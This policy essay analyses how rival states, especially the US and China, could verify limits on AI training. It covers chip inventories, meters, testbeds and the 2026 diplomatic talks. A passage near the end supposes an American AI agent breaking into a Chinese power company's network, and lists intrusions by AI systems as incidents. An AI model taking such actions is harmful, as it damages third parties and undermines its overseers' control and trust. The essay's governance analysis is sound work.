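Finally, the inspectorate must be able to staff the next stage. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors can count chips without such an engineer's skills, but they would probably need them to judge a training record.

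### From inventory to use: an illustration

This example uses invented numbers. States A and B have agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A lists 4 million chips and B lists 1 million, all with the usual speed. Inspectors have checked the two inventories for a year, and each state must now decide whether to let the other meter its data centres.

| Part of the test | Requirement | State A | State B |
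|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of listed chips | 380 a year per million chips, with none missing | 1,520 checks, none missing | 380 checks, none missing |
| Planted violations | 29 found out of 29, or 45 out of 46 | 45 out of 46 | 29 out of 29 |
| Chips in factory records but not in the inventory | No more than 4,000 unexplained | 2,500 | 12,000, then 3,000 |
| Trial of the meters | 90 days on 5 per cent of chips | 200,000 chips | 50,000 chips |

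B fails at first because factory records show 12,000 chips that are missing from its inventory. Over the next two months it accounts for 9,000 of them, which were still boxed in a warehouse, and the remaining 3,000 are within the cap on unaccounted-for chips. If the two states had not set the cap beforehand, A's hawks could now call the 3,000 chips proof of bad faith, and B's hawks could point to A's own 2,500.

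The meter trial comes next. The host runs ordinary work, declared training and disguised training in the metered halls, and the verifier has to tell them apart. The trial shows whether the meters work, but it gives A very little protection, because B can still run anything on its other 950,000 chips. As the table shows, metering a larger share of B's chips would help A little until almost all of them were covered.

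| Share of B's chips with meters | Chips without meters | Time those chips need for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950,000 | 3 days |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6 days |
| 90% | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 290 days |
| 99.6% | 4,000 | 2 years |

If B added meters to another tenth of its chips every few months, it would reveal more about its operations each time, but A would gain almost no assurance until the end. It makes more sense to try the meters on a small share and then move quickly to nearly all the chips. B's 3,000 missing chips also count towards the 4,000 that can safely go unmonitored, so B could leave only 1,000 of its known chips without meters.

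In month 18, both states start installing meters everywhere unless one of them names a part of the test that the other failed. If one does, they have 60 days to settle the objection. If they cannot, the trial meters are removed, the owners keep their readings and the inventory checks continue.

### The speed objection

If A and B need six months to fit the meters, they will complete the move from checking inventory to checking use two years after the inventory checks began. The test they passed may be out of date by then, because at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP will be equivalent to the original threshold. B's 3,000 missing chips could perform that much computation in 107 days, whereas they would have needed more than two and a half years to reach the original threshold.

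The history of the nuclear test ban supports this objection. The Group of Scientific Experts, which worked out how countries could detect underground tests by sharing seismic data, began work in 1976. It ran international trials in 1984 and 1991 and started another in 1995, the year before the test-ban treaty opened for signature. The physics of nuclear explosions stayed the same over those two decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Twenty years would contain 10 to 40 such cycles, and even a verification system that took four years to develop could arrive two to eight cycles late. A state that wanted no limits could use this delay to avoid them by insisting on careful science.

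Delay can also make the early stages less useful. The case for starting with chip factories, for example, depends on there being few of them. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely it is that AI hardware spreads, supply-chain bottlenecks loosen and AI systems speed up AI research.

But two decades is a poor measure of how long the technical work has to take. Governments did not begin negotiating the comprehensive test ban until 1994, so the expert group spent most of its existence preparing for talks that nobody had scheduled. The negotiations then took less than three years, and the diplomats had a tested design to work from. The treaty has still not entered into force, but its monitoring network detects nuclear tests. This is a good reason to start the technical work on AI early, though not a reason to expect politics to move faster.

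### Ways to save time

Rivals could run joint trials before they negotiate a treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification research is well suited to such cooperation. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the United States and China could develop methods that both trust. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, which are therefore not independent endorsements. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues for preparing the tools before governments need them. It describes a testbed of H100 servers with a government-funded red team to try to defeat the monitoring.

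In the example, a testbed could have measured the meters' error rates before the agreement started, which would have saved several months. But a testbed would not show how the meters perform in a building with 100,000 chips. Each side would also learn what the monitors miss. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical limits do, so these problems may be what delays a joint trial.

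States could also work on several stages at once. If the four stages needed one, one, two and four years of preparation, preparing them in order would take eight years and preparing them together would take four. Published estimates of preparation time range from about a year for Avellar and Grunewald's export checks to several years for the data-centre checks of Harack and colleagues, who add that some other agreements could rely on existing hardware. If states work in parallel, one may open its training runs before it knows whether its rival has declared all its chips. States can avoid most of that danger if engineers prepare all the stages together but governments still disclose information in order.

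A harsher response is to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. The draft by Scher and colleagues already applies this principle to factories, where production stops if monitoring isn't possible. Inspectors can confirm that a hall is idle much more easily than they can tell training from inference, because an idle hall draws almost no power. The rule would also give owners a financial reason to get the meters installed quickly. At the mid-2025 price of $31,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3.1 billion, so if they last five years, each idle year wastes about $620 million.

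The rule suits a ban better than an agreement that only requires warning of large training runs, because under such an agreement the harm from shutting down ordinary commercial work would outweigh the benefit of the warning. The rule also gives a rival an incentive to keep finding the monitoring inadequate, since each finding would idle the other side's chips. It does nothing about undeclared chips.

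A state might instead buy time by slowing its own AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead or needing an agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a one-sided slowdown would not work. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That would leave time for the meter trial in the example but not for the whole transition.

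### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Neither the US nor China has announced any arrangement for verifying the other's AI development, but they have resumed official talks on AI. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The previous official talks had taken place two years earlier, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The first session of the new dialogue took place around the Washington summit in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

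At that summit the presidents also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they agreed to use the term "super intelligence" as well. The Chinese foreign ministry continued to call the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An investor quoted there said the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who is at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash could each count as an incident.

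Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Exchanging test methods brings the two countries closer to what the content stage covers, but it would not show either country whether the other had tested a particular model.

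Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It would be extremely hard to verify, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, and no army will let a rival inspect its command software.

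The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but new American restrictions on technology exports had come only days earlier.

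Chinese leaders and researchers have said more about the purpose of cooperation than about inspections. At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for technological monitoring and early warning, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants an agreement and selected the statements in that memo, so they show that Chinese support exists but not how far it goes. Xi also told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by China's state news agency cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An essay from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, urges both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose.

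A more technical publication from the centre, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, recommends rigorous tests before release and tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Someone besides the developer would also hold these records, and cryptography could prove facts about them to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or data. The proposals concern use and content and do not depend on a chip count, but a rival state would still need to know whether the records covered every model.

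Such records could make the incident channel more useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the attack was not deliberate, according to a researcher cited by The Straits Times. A telephone call would give Beijing only Washington's word, but a record that the developer could not have altered would show which model acted and what instructions it had received. The two countries might therefore try content checks on a single accident long before they exchanged lists of chips.

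Most of the analysts who have commented expect modest steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, said that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and proposes that the two countries improve AI safety on parallel tracks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the dialogue should remain an exchange of technical practice and exclude export controls. Excluding export controls would make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also prevent the United States from offering chip supplies, one of the few things it could offer China in return for access to its chip plants.

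### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which would themselves be subject to verification, called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together. Voters may be receptive. In a poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but they were not asked whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in return for a slowdown.

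AI companies have also proposed placing outside evaluators in their own laboratories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes simple methods that inspectors could use there now. They would work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them about their projects, examine the hardware and read digital records. According to the article, an unapproved training run would then be about as hard to hide as an aircraft taking off in front of an air-traffic controller.

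This plan starts near the content stage and avoids much of the delay raised in the speed objection, because evaluators can begin before the specialised hardware exists. An evaluator who sits with a research team may also notice a change in training methods that makes a FLOP threshold obsolete. A power meter would not detect this change. But the comparison with an airport holds only for laboratories that admit inspectors. An evaluator at a company cannot see a government project on a military base, so the other side would still need chip records and intelligence to look for one.

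An American evaluator who reports to an American company or agency could help the US government enforce its own rules, but China would have no reason to rely on the findings. To reassure China, the evaluators would have to include Chinese inspectors or work for a body that China trusted, but they would then be working alongside the people who know the laboratory's most valuable secrets.
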